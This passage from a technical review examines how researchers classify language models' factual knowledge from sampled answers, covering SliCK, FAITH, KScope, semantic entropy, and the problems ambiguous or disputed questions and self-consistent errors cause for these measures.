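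Training the small model Qwen 2.5 1.5B on an equal mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts lowered its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts by about 13 percentage points and on MaybeKnown facts by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%. Two larger models showed the same pattern. Facts that a model recalls under only some prompts are apparently easier to disturb, which supports treating them as a separate category.

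Training on HighlyKnown facts alone did the least damage to the two stronger categories, but it cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15–17% to 4–5%. Training on the mixture left that accuracy at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easily recalled facts makes hard-to-recall ones even harder to recall. The evidence is thin, because fewer than 200 of their 3,530 facts (5.3%) were WeaklyKnown, and the fall amounts to some 20 answers.

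By definition, the model's greedy answers to a WeaklyKnown question were wrong under all 20 prompts. Yet the model got about one in six of these questions right when Kaplan and colleagues tested it at the start of the training experiment, which suggests that the line between WeaklyKnown and MaybeKnown depends heavily on the prompt.

### Combining correctness with agreement

*FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks whether any sampled answer is right and whether semantic entropy is zero, meaning that all the answers agree. Combining the two results gives four cases, in which the model always gives the right answer, sometimes gives it, repeats one wrong answer, or gives various wrong answers. The paper calls agreement "honesty", which is misleading because a model that repeats the same mistake counts as honest.

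They draw only six samples per question, each with a different worked example. They assume that a model with the relevant knowledge answers correctly at least half the time, so it would give six wrong answers at most 1.6% of the time. This assumption excludes the facts that SliCK calls WeaklyKnown. If the right answer has a probability of 0.2, all six samples miss it 26% of the time.

The agreement half of the rule is even weaker because Dong and colleagues sample at temperature 0.2, which changes the previous section's split of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.88 and 0.12. All six samples then match about 48% of the time.

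### KScope: counting the leading answers

Entropy can be nearly the same whether one answer leads or two are tied, as the splits of 8–1–1 and 5–5 showed in the second section. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a model spreads its probability over three answers as either 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1 or 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is about 1.37 bits (0.95 nats) either way. The paper therefore classifies a model's knowledge first by how many answers share the highest probability, and then by whether the right answer is among them.

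| Answers sharing the lead | Right answer among them | Right answer not among them |
|---|---|---|
| One | Consistent correct | Consistent wrong |
| More than one, but not all | Conflicting correct | Conflicting wrong |
| All | Absent | Cannot occur |

Because the true probabilities are unknown, KScope uses four statistical tests to estimate the status from samples. Each test checks whether the sampled answers would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if a simple hypothesis were true. The steps for a question with three options are as follows.

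1. A binomial test checks whether more than half of the replies are invalid, meaning that the model refuses or gives an answer outside the options. If so, the knowledge is absent.
2. A multinomial test compares the valid answers with an even split among the three options. If they are compatible with an even split, the knowledge is absent.
3. Likelihood ratio tests compare the even split with three alternatives, in each of which two options tie for the lead and the remaining one is less likely. The program discards alternatives that contradict the observed order and applies a stricter threshold because it runs several tests. If more than one alternative passes, it picks the one that fits best. If none passes, the knowledge is absent.
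4. A binomial test compares the two remaining options. If one is significantly more common, the knowledge is consistent. Otherwise it is conflicting.

If 100 answers divide 45–45–10, that division is about three million times as likely under a tie between the first two options as under an even three-way split, so the third option drops out. The remaining two have 45 answers each, so the status is conflicting. A 60–20–20 division is about 79 times as likely under a tie between the first option and either of the others as under an even split. Step 3 then leaves a comparison of 60 against 20, which would occur less than once in 100,000 times if the two options were equally likely, so the status is consistent. A 40–33–27 division would not get past step 2, because equal probabilities often produce a division that uneven.

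Step 4 tests whether one answer leads, however small the lead. When answers are divided between two options, a split of about 60% to 40% is enough for a consistent verdict with 100 answers, and about 53% to 47% is enough with 1,000. A real model will hardly ever give two answers exactly equal probabilities, so with enough samples almost every conflict would be classed as consistent knowledge. A "conflicting" verdict thus means that there were too few samples to show which answer leads, and it is comparable between studies only if they use the same number of samples.

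### What KScope found, and what three options do to the result

Xiao and colleagues drew 100 answers per question at temperature 1, spread over 20 paraphrases. They chose these numbers because the statuses for one Llama model on one dataset had largely stopped changing at that point. The tests treat the 100 answers as independent, but answers to the same paraphrase are probably similar, which would make the verdicts somewhat overconfident.

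They tested nine models, three sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets are medical. Hemonc has 6,212 comparisons of cancer treatments, with the options superior, inferior and no difference, and PubMedQA has 1,000 research questions with the options yes, no and maybe. The other two are Natural Questions, with 3,596 Google searches, and HotpotQA, with 6,119 questions that require combining several facts.

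Without supporting text, the models had consistent knowledge, right or wrong, more often than conflicting knowledge. Larger models in each family had consistent correct knowledge more often, and all models had it less often on the medical questions. Adding passages that contained the evidence increased consistent correct knowledge for every model and dataset, most of all on HotpotQA. When knowledge was conflicting, the right answer was usually one of the two leading options, but two options chosen at random from three would include it two-thirds of the time.

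The statuses also predicted how models respond to different versions of a passage, which is some evidence that they are more than labels. A summary written to keep the original's important features changed more answers to consistent correct for every status except consistent wrong. For consistent wrong answers, naming a credible source for the passage helped more.

Natural Questions and HotpotQA normally have open answers. To compare all four datasets directly, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-4o write two wrong options for each question, similar in type to the right answer. This changes what the test measures, because the model, which is told to reason briefly first, only has to recognise the right answer or rule out the alternatives. The wrong options also come from GPT-4o rather than from the tested model's own rival answers. Suppose a model splits evenly between 1931 and 1932 when asked an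 open question about the year a bridge opened. Given the options 1931, 1925 and 1940, it may pick 1931 every time and be counted as having consistent correct knowledge, because 1932 is not an option.

The opposite error can occur when one of GPT-4o's options is plausible enough that a model chooses it despite never producing it unprompted, which creates a conflict. The reported shares therefore measure how consistently models choose among three given answers, and they may overstate or understate how often a single answer is the most common when a model answers freely.

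Xiao and colleagues explain how to apply KScope to open questions, by clustering the sampled answers and treating each cluster as an option, but they did not test this. The method has problems in the cases that matter most for uniqueness. If all 100 answers agree, the single cluster is both the only leader and the complete set of options, so the definitions of consistent and absent knowledge both apply. If the answers split 50–50 between two clusters, the two options tie for the lead and KScope would classify the knowledge as absent, although this is the clearest kind of conflict. An experimenter would need a separate rule for these cases or would have to include options that the model never gave.

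### The same answers under different rules

To compare the rules, suppose 100 answers about the bridge are split among 1931, 1932 and 1933, either 45–45–10 or 60–20–20. In the first split, 1931 and 1932 are equally common, so it makes no difference which of them is right. For the second, the table shows both possibilities. SliCK also requires greedy answers, so assume that each year is a single token and that the choice of prompt has only a slight effect.

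| Rule | 45–45–10, 1931 right | 60–20–20, 1931 right | 60–20–20, 1932 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known above 70% correct, absent at zero | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Five levels of share correct | 25–50% | 50–75% | Up to 25% |
| SliCK | Probably MaybeKnown | HighlyKnown | WeaklyKnown |
| Any right answer, and zero entropy or not | Known but inconsistent | Known but inconsistent | Known but inconsistent |
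| Semantic entropy alone | 0.95 nats | 0.95 nats | 0.95 nats |
| KScope | Conflicting correct | Consistent correct | Consistent wrong |

SliCK and KScope both distinguish the 45–45–10 split from the 60–20–20 split, because both depend on which answer leads. In the 45–45–10 case, a small effect of the prompt can tip the greedy answer either way, so MaybeKnown is the likely result. But both rules give the 60–20–20 split their highest rating when 1931 is right, even though 40 of the 100 answers name another year. The 70% cut-off is stricter and excludes this question, but it also excludes the evenly split one, so it does not distinguish between them.

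In the last column, the model's 100 answers are the same as in the column before, but a different reference answer lowers the SliCK category from HighlyKnown to WeaklyKnown. With KScope, only the second word of the verdict changes, because the four tests do not use the reference answer. The experimenter needs it only afterwards, to label the result correct or wrong.

### Which rules can show that an answer is unique

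A high share of correct answers can be evidence that a model holds a unique answer, but a low share doesn't rule one out. If 98% of the samples are correct, all rival answers together make up only 2%. But if a model gives the same wrong answer, "Louisiana", in all 170 replies about Benedict, SliCK still labels the fact Unknown.

This matters in experiments where a supplied text contradicts a model's memory. A model that consistently gives the same wrong answer has an answer for the text to contradict, but a rule based on correctness classes it as lacking knowledge. Rules based on agreement avoid this, and they also work for questions with no recorded right answer. The agreement-based rules above are semantic entropy, the agreement half of Dong and colleagues' rule and the four tests of KScope.

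None of these published tests is quite right. Entropy does not show how many answers lead, zero entropy in six samples is too easy to reach at a low temperature, and KScope accepts a narrow lead. A test for uniqueness should set a minimum probability for the leading answer, such as 95%, and require enough agreement among the samples to support it. For 100 samples, that means no more than one dissenting answer. Questions that fail can then go through KScope's tests to see whether one answer leads, several share the lead or the samples show no preference. Both divisions in the table fail the uniqueness test. The 45–45–10 division is a contested fact, and the 60–20–20 division is a clear preference with substantial rivals.

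## If the answers scatter, is the fact missing, disputed or badly asked for?

A question can fail the uniqueness test even when the sampling is sound and the clustering doesn't separate equivalent answers. The model may have no stored answer, or its training data may have contained rival answers, and in both cases it doesn't hold a unique fact. But a question can also have several right answers or several possible readings, and then the answers may scatter even if the model knows everything the question could be asking for.

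### Four causes of scatter

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, probably because the fact was missing. The model could produce a plausible date but apparently had nothing stored that favoured the right one.

Training data can contain conflicting answers because facts change or because sources disagree. News articles from different years name different managers for the same football club. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example of disagreement, the question "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" The collapse of Roman institutions supports "yes", while the achievements of the Carolingian and Islamic worlds support "no". If a model learns both answers, it has an intra-memory conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues distinguish this from conflicts between the model's memory and a supplied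 text, and from conflicts between two supplied texts.

A clear question can have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. A model that answers "Royalists" five times and "Parliamentarians" five times has answered correctly every time.

Finally, people can read the same question in different ways. Staliūnaitė and colleagues ask how many levels the video game Pac-Man has. The answer is 256 counting all of them, but 21 counting only those before the difficulty stops rising. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier finding that more than half of the Google searches in NQ-Open are underspecified, though the people who typed them presumably thought they were clear. Someone who asks where the World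 Cup will be usually wants to know the country, but a fan who lives in that country may want the cities.

A 5–5 split has the same semantic entropy whichever of these causes produced it, but the right response depends on the cause. A system that lacks a fact should look it up or decline to answer, and a system that receives an ambiguous question should ask what the user means. If a question has several right answers, the system can give any of them.

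### Uncertainty from missing knowledge and uncertainty in the question or data

Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the data. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has essentially one correct continuation, so a model that is uncertain here lacks knowledge, and more training could help. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, and no amount of training would reduce them to one.

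Missing facts clearly belong to the epistemic kind, but the other three causes are harder to classify. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares intra-memory conflict to aleatoric uncertainty because the conflict comes from inconsistent training data. Yet aleatoric uncertainty is supposed to be impossible to reduce, and better training data could teach a model which of two answers is out of date. Goloburda and colleagues similarly note that a user can remove the uncertainty in an ambiguous question by explaining what they meant. They also point out that a choice among several right answers is real variety in meaning and should not count as noise.

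For reasons like these, Ou and colleagues consider the two-way division too crude for language models, though still a useful starting point. It is also hard to apply. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to measure only missing knowledge and therefore uses carefully prepared questions, but acknowledges that they probably still contain some ambiguity. When testing for stored facts, asking which of the four causes applies is more informative.

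This matters for the results in earlier sections because most researchers test their measures on questions meant to have one answer. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built two sets of ambiguous questions with known distributions of right answers. Existing measures of uncertainty did well on unambiguous questions but little better than chance on the ambiguous ones. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Tomov and colleagues also explained this by proving that measures based on agreement among samples are guaranteed to track missing knowledge only if there is no aleatoric uncertainty.

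### DynamicQA and facts that change

Marjanović and colleagues tested whether rival answers in the training data cause scatter. Their dataset, DynamicQA, has 2,500 questions about static facts, 2,495 about facts that change over time and 694 about disputed facts. They could not check what the models had been trained on, so they used editing records instead. A fact counted as static if nobody had edited its entry in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and as changing if its entry had more than one edit. For disputed facts, they searched controversial Wikipedia articles for words that one editor had changed and another had changed back.

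In one study, three chat models with 7 billion parameters each answered every question ten times. The abstract reports that the models show more intra-memory conflict for changing and disputed facts than for facts with a single answer. However, the semantic entropies for questions asked without a supporting passage only weakly support this.

| Type of fact | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
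| Static | 17.71 | 11.49 | 10.43 |
| Changing | 17.35 | 11.74 | 11.09 |
| Disputed | 18.97 | 12.42 | 10.40 |

Static facts had the lowest entropy only with Mistral. Changing facts had the lowest with Llama 2, and disputed facts had the lowest with Qwen2, by a very small margin. The differences between types of fact were at most 1.6 points, whereas Llama 2's scores were about five to nine points higher than those of the other two models.

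These numbers are all far above 2.30 nats, the highest entropy that cluster shares from ten answers can give, which suggests a problem with the measure. Marjanović and colleagues used Kuhn and colleagues' estimate, the average of −ln P over the clusters, without rescaling the probabilities or adjusting for length. Long answers therefore score high whatever they mean. Suppose ten differently worded sentences all state the same fact, and each has 24 tokens with a probability of 0.6 per token. The formula gives a score of about 10, although the semantic entropy should be zero. Differences in answer length could easily hide a difference in conflict.

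The static facts are also a poor comparison group. Most of the questions concern obscure subjects, and without a passage the models answered only 9% to 13% of the static ones correctly, so their answers would scatter because they lacked the facts. Comparing ignorance with conflict might therefore give similar entropies even if both cause a lot of scatter.

As further evidence for their claim, Marjanović and colleagues gave the models passages that supported a particular answer and counted how often a model switched to it. The models switched in 61% to 78% of cases for static facts and in 45% to 61% for changing ones. Without a passage, they also assigned lower probability to the target answers for changing and disputed facts. Both results would make sense if rival answers were competing in the model's memory, but there are other possible explanations. For example, the target answers may have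 been less familiar or the passages less clear.

Marjanović and colleagues then examined Llama 2's answers about changing facts more closely. Semantic entropy was unrelated to the popularity of the subject, a proxy for how much the model was likely to know, and to the number of edits, a proxy for rival answers. It was also unrelated to how far a passage shifted the model's answers, with a correlation of 0.003. They suggest that other effects of training, such as words that often occur together, also contribute to the entropy. The number of edits is also an imperfect proxy, since an edit may correct an error or add a missing detail without putting a rival answer into the training data. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, which reviews this work, concludes that the field needs new measures of intra-memory conflict.

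### Locating rival facts inside a model

Experimenters who plant a conflict in a model's training data know exactly where it is. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) wrote short biographies of 2,000 invented people. For half, they wrote a second biography that differed in one detail, such as the person's university. They trained four models of 1 to 4 billion parameters on these texts, then trained a clean copy of each without the contradictory biographies.

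Pham and colleagues compared the two copies with the logit lens, which converts the network's state at each layer into a next-token prediction. In GPT-2 XL, both copies' predictions became steadily more certain up to layer 40, near the end of the network. After that, the clean copy's entropy kept falling towards zero, while the conflicted copy's rose towards 1 as some probability moved to competing tokens. The other three models showed the same pattern. Rival answers in the training data can therefore cause scatter, although they could not be identified from the scatter in DynamicQA.

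To find out which parts of the network were responsible, the researchers copied internal activity from the clean model into the conflicted one and counted how often the answer switched. Replacing one layer's attention output switched 21% to 67% of answers with planted conflicts, depending on the model, and 14% to 43% with conflicts based on DynamicQA. Replacing individual attention heads, the units that carry information between positions in the text, switched more answers than replacing a layer, but the gap between planted and DynamicQA conflicts was similar. Heads that supported only one of the two answers were also more common with planted conflicts.

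Pham and colleagues found no single circuit that handles conflicts in general. They think it more likely that separate circuits retrieve the rival facts, and that the prompt determines which signal is stronger. This would explain why an answer can depend on the question's wording.

Even the DynamicQA conflicts in this study were partly artificial, because the researchers trained the models on passages with an alternative answer inserted. Their method also requires both rival answers in advance, so experimenters can use it to study how a known conflict works, but not to determine whether an unexplained 5–5 split comes from a conflict or a guess.

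### Ambiguous questions and questions with several right answers

Cole and colleagues examined what repetition among samples shows when the question itself is unclear. They write the probability of an answer a to a question q as a sum over the possible readings d:

P(a | q) = Σ P(a | d) P(d | q)

The model can be uncertain about what the question means, about the answer given a meaning, or both. If it has a 0.5 probability of reading the Pac-Man question as asking about all levels, and it knows both numbers, it will answer 256 half the time and 21 half the time.

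One study drew ten samples per question from Google's PaLM at temperature 0.5 and measured repetition as the fraction that exactly matched the greedy answer. It compared repetition with the probability that the model assigned to its answer. On clear questions from Google searches, the two scores separated correct from incorrect answers about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.830 for repetition and 0.843 for probability. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous searches with their possible readings, repetition still scored 0.821 but probability fell to 0.731. The format may explain part of this fall, because on ambiguous questions the model sometimes wrote out a reading before its answer, and the extra text affects the probability.

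Repetition therefore remained a good guide to errors, but Cole and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it fitted any of the listed readings. When they required it to fit the reading closest to the one the model had written, the AUROC was 0.812. The model was also right less often on AmbigQA than on the clear questions. If it had to be at least 80% accurate, it could answer 45% of the clear questions but only 26% of those in AmbigQA.

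Repetition did not help identify which questions were ambiguous. Cole and colleagues tried to predict ambiguity from their scores, and the best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for labelling every question ambiguous.

Goloburda and colleagues separated the causes more cleanly by writing three versions of each question. They started with questions that have several answers. GPT-5 rewrote each one so that only one answer was right, and then rewrote the original to ask for any one of the answers. It made the ambiguous version by removing a necessary detail from the question with one right answer. People checked and corrected the results, which left 539 questions of each type.

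They tested 16 measures of uncertainty on five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B. They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much accuracy improves when a system discards its most uncertain answers. A ratio of 1 means the measure ranks answers in the best possible order for discarding, and 0 means it does no better than a random order.

| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions |
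|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Number of clusters | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

All 16 measures did worse in both of the harder settings, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several right answers, correct replies look uncertain. If a model spreads its probability evenly over N right answers, the entropy is ln N. With eight right answers this is 2.08 nats, close to the maximum for ten samples, even though the model knows all eight. Goloburda and colleagues found that the uncertainty scores of correct and wrong replies overlapped more on such questions.

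An experimenter who has a list of the right answers can correct for this by adding up their shares. Goloburda and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the probability of the leading answer fell as the number of right answers grew, while the total for all right answers stayed about the same. A model that knows a topic well should therefore give the right answers a high total probability, even if no single answer stands out.

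Ambiguous questions can also make a model look too certain. The models almost never asked for clarification and tended to answer one reading consistently. Their uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on questions they got wrong. Ten matching answers to the Pac-Man question might only mean that the model always reads it the same way. The model might have an equally stable answer to the other reading, or no answer to it.

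This habit may also explain why repetition worked so well for Cole and colleagues. If a model usually settles on one reading, its samples will agree when it has stored the answer to that reading and scatter when it has not, much as with a clear question. Cole and colleagues accepted a correct answer to one reading, whereas Goloburda and colleagues counted any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong. The two groups therefore disagree more about what a model should do with an unclear question than about how models behave.

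### Asking clarified versions of the question

One way to separate the causes is to remove the ambiguity and see whether the scatter disappears. *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes a method. A language model writes several clarifications of the question, each settling its meaning differently. The experimenter adds each clarification to the question, collects answers and divides their total entropy into entropy within versions and disagreement between versions, as the fourth section did for paraphrases. Disagreement between the clarified versions measures ambiguity because they differ in meaning. The remaining scatter within each version should come mostly from missing knowledge. Here is how three imaginary models might answer two clarified versions of the Pac-Man question, one about all levels and one about those before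 the difficulty stops rising.

| Model | All levels | Levels before difficulty stops rising | Total entropy | Within versions | Between versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows both answers | Always 256 | Always 21 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Guesses between the two | 256 or 21, evenly | 256 or 21, evenly | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Knows only the total | Always 256 | Always 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method correctly separates the first two models, which have the same total entropy. It fails with the third, because the model's ignorance of one reading makes the question look unambiguous.

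Causes other than missing knowledge can also raise the entropy within versions. The 2023 paper has to assume that ambiguity in the question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty, and notes that its result differs from epistemic uncertainty in the traditional sense. Answers will also scatter within a version if the clarified question still has several right answers, or if the training data contained rival ones.

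Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that the answers are the weak point of this method. A model that lacks knowledge may give the same answer to two different readings, which hides the ambiguity, or different answers to two clarifications that mean the same thing, which suggests ambiguity where there is none. They instead group the clarifications by meaning, without using the answers, and compute the entropy of the groups, optionally weighted by how plausible each reading is.

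They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 3.2 90B on text questions, questions about images and requests for database queries. The new method's AUROC for recognising ambiguous inputs averaged 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that used answers. Most of the advantage came from the images and database queries. On AmbigQA, which is closest to the questions in this report, the figures were 0.670 and 0.667, but the new method used only 144 to 157 output tokens per question instead of 401 to 645.

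Nahum and colleagues also showed that an estimate of ambiguity based on a model's answers is affected by the model's ignorance. They kept the questions and clarifications the same and changed only the model that answered. On AmbigQA, using smaller models lowered the AUROC of the ambiguity estimates by up to 4.2 percentage points.

An AUROC of 0.67 is too low for judging a single question. The model that writes the clarifications can omit a reading or produce one that nobody would intend. Some readings also make no difference to the answer. Nahum and colleagues give the example of the world's tallest building, which can be the same whether height is measured to the tip or to the highest occupied floor. They count the question as ambiguous because the distinction might matter later in a conversation. This ambiguity doesn't affect a test for a unique answer, provided that every reasonable reading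 has the same right answer.

### Predicting ambiguity separately

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise ambiguous questions from measures of uncertainty. Across five models, its AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73 on AmbigQA, but only 0.61 to 0.65 on TriviaQA and on a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence.

The spread of the answers was little help in recognising ambiguous questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy and the number of clusters each had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. Cole and colleagues also found repetition nearly useless for this. The model's hidden states did better, at 0.71 to 0.73, which suggests that models represent some information about ambiguity that does not show in their answers.

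Staliūnaitė and colleagues studied ambiguity mainly to predict errors. They found that error rates rose strongly with semantic entropy when a question was clear but only weakly when it was ambiguous. They therefore built an error predictor with separate parts for clear and ambiguous questions, and used the classifier to weight each part. For semantic entropy with Qwen3-14B, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA.

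Surprisingly, the reference labels for ambiguity helped less than the classifier's predictions, with ratios of 0.471 and 0.673. Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest this may be because a graded score is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier may also partly detect something else associated with errors, such as question difficulty. Results for another measure they tested support this second explanation. On TriviaQA, its ratio rose from 0.204 to 0.568 with the predicted labels but did not improve with the reference labels, which a language model had written. The gain in predicting errors is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises ambiguity.

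In the paper's own example, the classifier gave the Pac-Man question a 53% probability of being ambiguous, compared with 44% for the question of how many lines a sonnet has, which is clear. This difference is too small for deciding whether a particular question belongs in a test of stored facts.

### Offering the model an answer

Ahdritz and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by offering the model an answer. Suppose a model gives scattered answers when asked what year a bridge opened. The experimenter asks again, this time starting the prompt with a copy of the question and the answer "1932". A model that lacks the fact may treat the copy as information and answer 1932. If the request is instead to name a desert animal, and the copy gives "camel", the model should still name other animals, since those are also correct.

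They first checked that a network can learn to behave this way. They trained a small language model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions, each a string of bits with a one-bit answer. If the string started with 0, the question had a fixed, randomly chosen answer that the model could memorise. If it started with 1, they drew a new random answer each time the question appeared. Some training prompts contained an earlier copy of the question with an answer, so the model could learn when copying was useful.

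After training, the model gave roughly equal probability to both answers for two example questions, one with a fixed answer and one with a random answer. When the prompt contained an answer to the first question, the model moved towards it, whether or not it was right. An answer in the prompt did not change its prediction for the second. This response distinguished two cases with the same initial uncertainty, but the difference was easy to learn because the first bit always indicated the type of question.

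Ordinary text has no such label, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. They picked out the words in Wikipedia articles that a small model was uncertain about. If a much larger model was confident about the same word, they classed the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge, and if the larger model was also uncertain, as uncertainty in the text. For each word, they gave the small model its own most likely candidates one at a time and recorded the lowest resulting entropy.

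With LLaMA 7B as the small model, this test told the two classes apart with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.71, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for the model's original entropy. With LLaMA 30B, the AUROC fell to 0.61. The result also depended on putting a start-of-document marker before each copy of the text. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.68 with the marker and 0.56 with no separator. The test failed on Pythia models, where its AUROC of 0.53 to 0.54 was no better than that of the original entropy.

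Some of the errors probably come from the labels. If neither model knows an obscure date, the method labels the uncertainty as inherent to the text, even though only one date is correct. The study also tested single tokens in running text, not full sampled answers to questions. Classifiers trained on the small model's hidden states did much better than the copying test, reaching an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 with LLaMA 7B on Wikipedia when the researchers left out borderline cases.

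This study did not test rival stored answers, the most important case for a test of uniqueness. In DynamicQA, models adopted the answer in a passage less often for changing facts than for static ones. If a model's answers scatter and it rarely adopts a suggested one, it might therefore store conflicting answers. But the question might equally have several right answers, so the test would work only on questions that the experimenter has already checked for a single right answer.

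### When scatter counts against a unique stored fact

None of these methods is reliable enough to diagnose a single question automatically, so it is better to remove unsuitable questions before sampling. A suitable question follows SimpleQA's rules and has the same answer under every reasonable reading. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has different answers under different readings, but adding "in total, including those after the difficulty stops rising" would largely fix this.

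The answer must also be settled. A question about something that changes needs a date, as in "Who managed the club on 1 January 2020?" If experts or reliable sources still disagree, the question has no single right answer for the model to store. But if the truth is settled and the training data repeats both the truth and a widespread myth, a model that alternates between them lacks a unique answer, and the scatter should count against it.

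A language model can help with this check by listing possible readings of the question, but a person should decide whether those readings are reasonable and whether they lead to different answers. The sampled answers are also worth reading. If two of them could both be right, the question's wording should be checked again.

Once a question passes these checks, substantial scatter at temperature 1 is good evidence that the model does not hold a unique answer, but it doesn't show whether the fact is missing or disputed. Two strong peaks suggest that the model has stored two conflicting answers. However, a model that has stored only that a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932 could produce the same peaks by guessing, and KScope would give both cases the same status. If the training data is public, the experimenter can search it for both answers. A conflict would be better supported if each answer appears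 repeatedly, and a guess would be more likely if neither appears.

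## If the answers agree, are they right?

Suppose a model says in 99 of 100 samples that a bridge opened in 1931. The question passes the uniqueness test, but the bridge may have opened in 1932. Agreement correlated with accuracy across SimpleQA's questions, but there are many exceptions, and drawing more samples doesn't reveal them. If a model gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.6, the majority answer is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and only about 2% of the time with 101.

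### How a model settles on a wrong answer

One cause of unanimous wrong answers is a misconception that the training data repeats more often than the truth. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often get wrong because of misconceptions. With five samples per question at temperature 0.7, the average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58. If entropy was calculated from the share of samples in each cluster, it would be zero when all five samples agreed and at least 0.50 nats otherwise (for a 4–1 split), so an average of 0.115 would mean that at least three-quarters of the wrong answers were unanimous. The study also used a nucleus cut-off of 0.9, which may have excluded some rival answers.

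A model can also confuse two similar things. If a little-known politician shares a name with a famous footballer, most training text containing that name is about the footballer, so the model may give the footballer's birthplace every time it is asked for the politician's. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined 22,267 queries and found that confident errors were disproportionately common for less popular subjects. Confusion with better-known subjects could explain this, though confident guessing about obscure subjects would produce the same pattern.

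Sometimes a model gives a wrong answer to one prompt even though it can answer correctly with another. In one example in *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal under a plain prompt, but named the Arctic fox when the prompt began by asking for truthful and accurate responses.

A model's own earlier text can have a similar effect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, had Qwen3 models write long factual answers and computed semantic entropy for each false claim. In the four models tested this way, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. This is apparently because the model continues from its first error as if it were true. Asking about each fact in a separate prompt avoids this problem.

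### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same wrong answer every time. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they sampled 15 more answers to the question at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the greedy answer, by the two-way entailment test, and inconsistent otherwise.

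Tan and colleagues tested five Qwen2.5 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion on TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. They did not establish why, but suggest that misconceptions in the training data or biases from later supervised training could be responsible.

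Even so, agreement can be stronger evidence in a larger model. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and is unanimously right on 400, unanimously wrong on 100 and inconsistently wrong on 400. A larger model is unanimously right on 750, unanimously wrong on 100 and inconsistently wrong on 100. (The remaining answers are right but not unanimous.) The chance that a unanimous answer is wrong falls from 20% to about 12%. However, the share of all errors that are unanimous rises from 20% to 50%, so a warning system based on disagreement misses a larger fraction of the mistakes. Tan and colleagues counted only errors, but judging how far to trust a unanimous answer also requires counting the unanimous answers that were right.

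The test also counts some errors as self-consistent even though the model would sometimes answer differently at temperature 1. If a model gives a one-token wrong answer with probability 0.9 at temperature 1 and the right answer with probability 0.1, all 15 samples at temperature 0.5 will repeat the error 83% of the time. For some of the self-consistent errors, the right answer may therefore have appeared if the model had been sampled 100 times at temperature 1.

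### Why semantic entropy fails on these errors

Tan and colleagues then tested how well several methods detect each kind of error. They made one set of questions in which all the errors were self-consistent and another in which all were inconsistent. Each set had as many errors and as many correct answers as the other. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and both sets of questions.

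| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier on the model's internal state, trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

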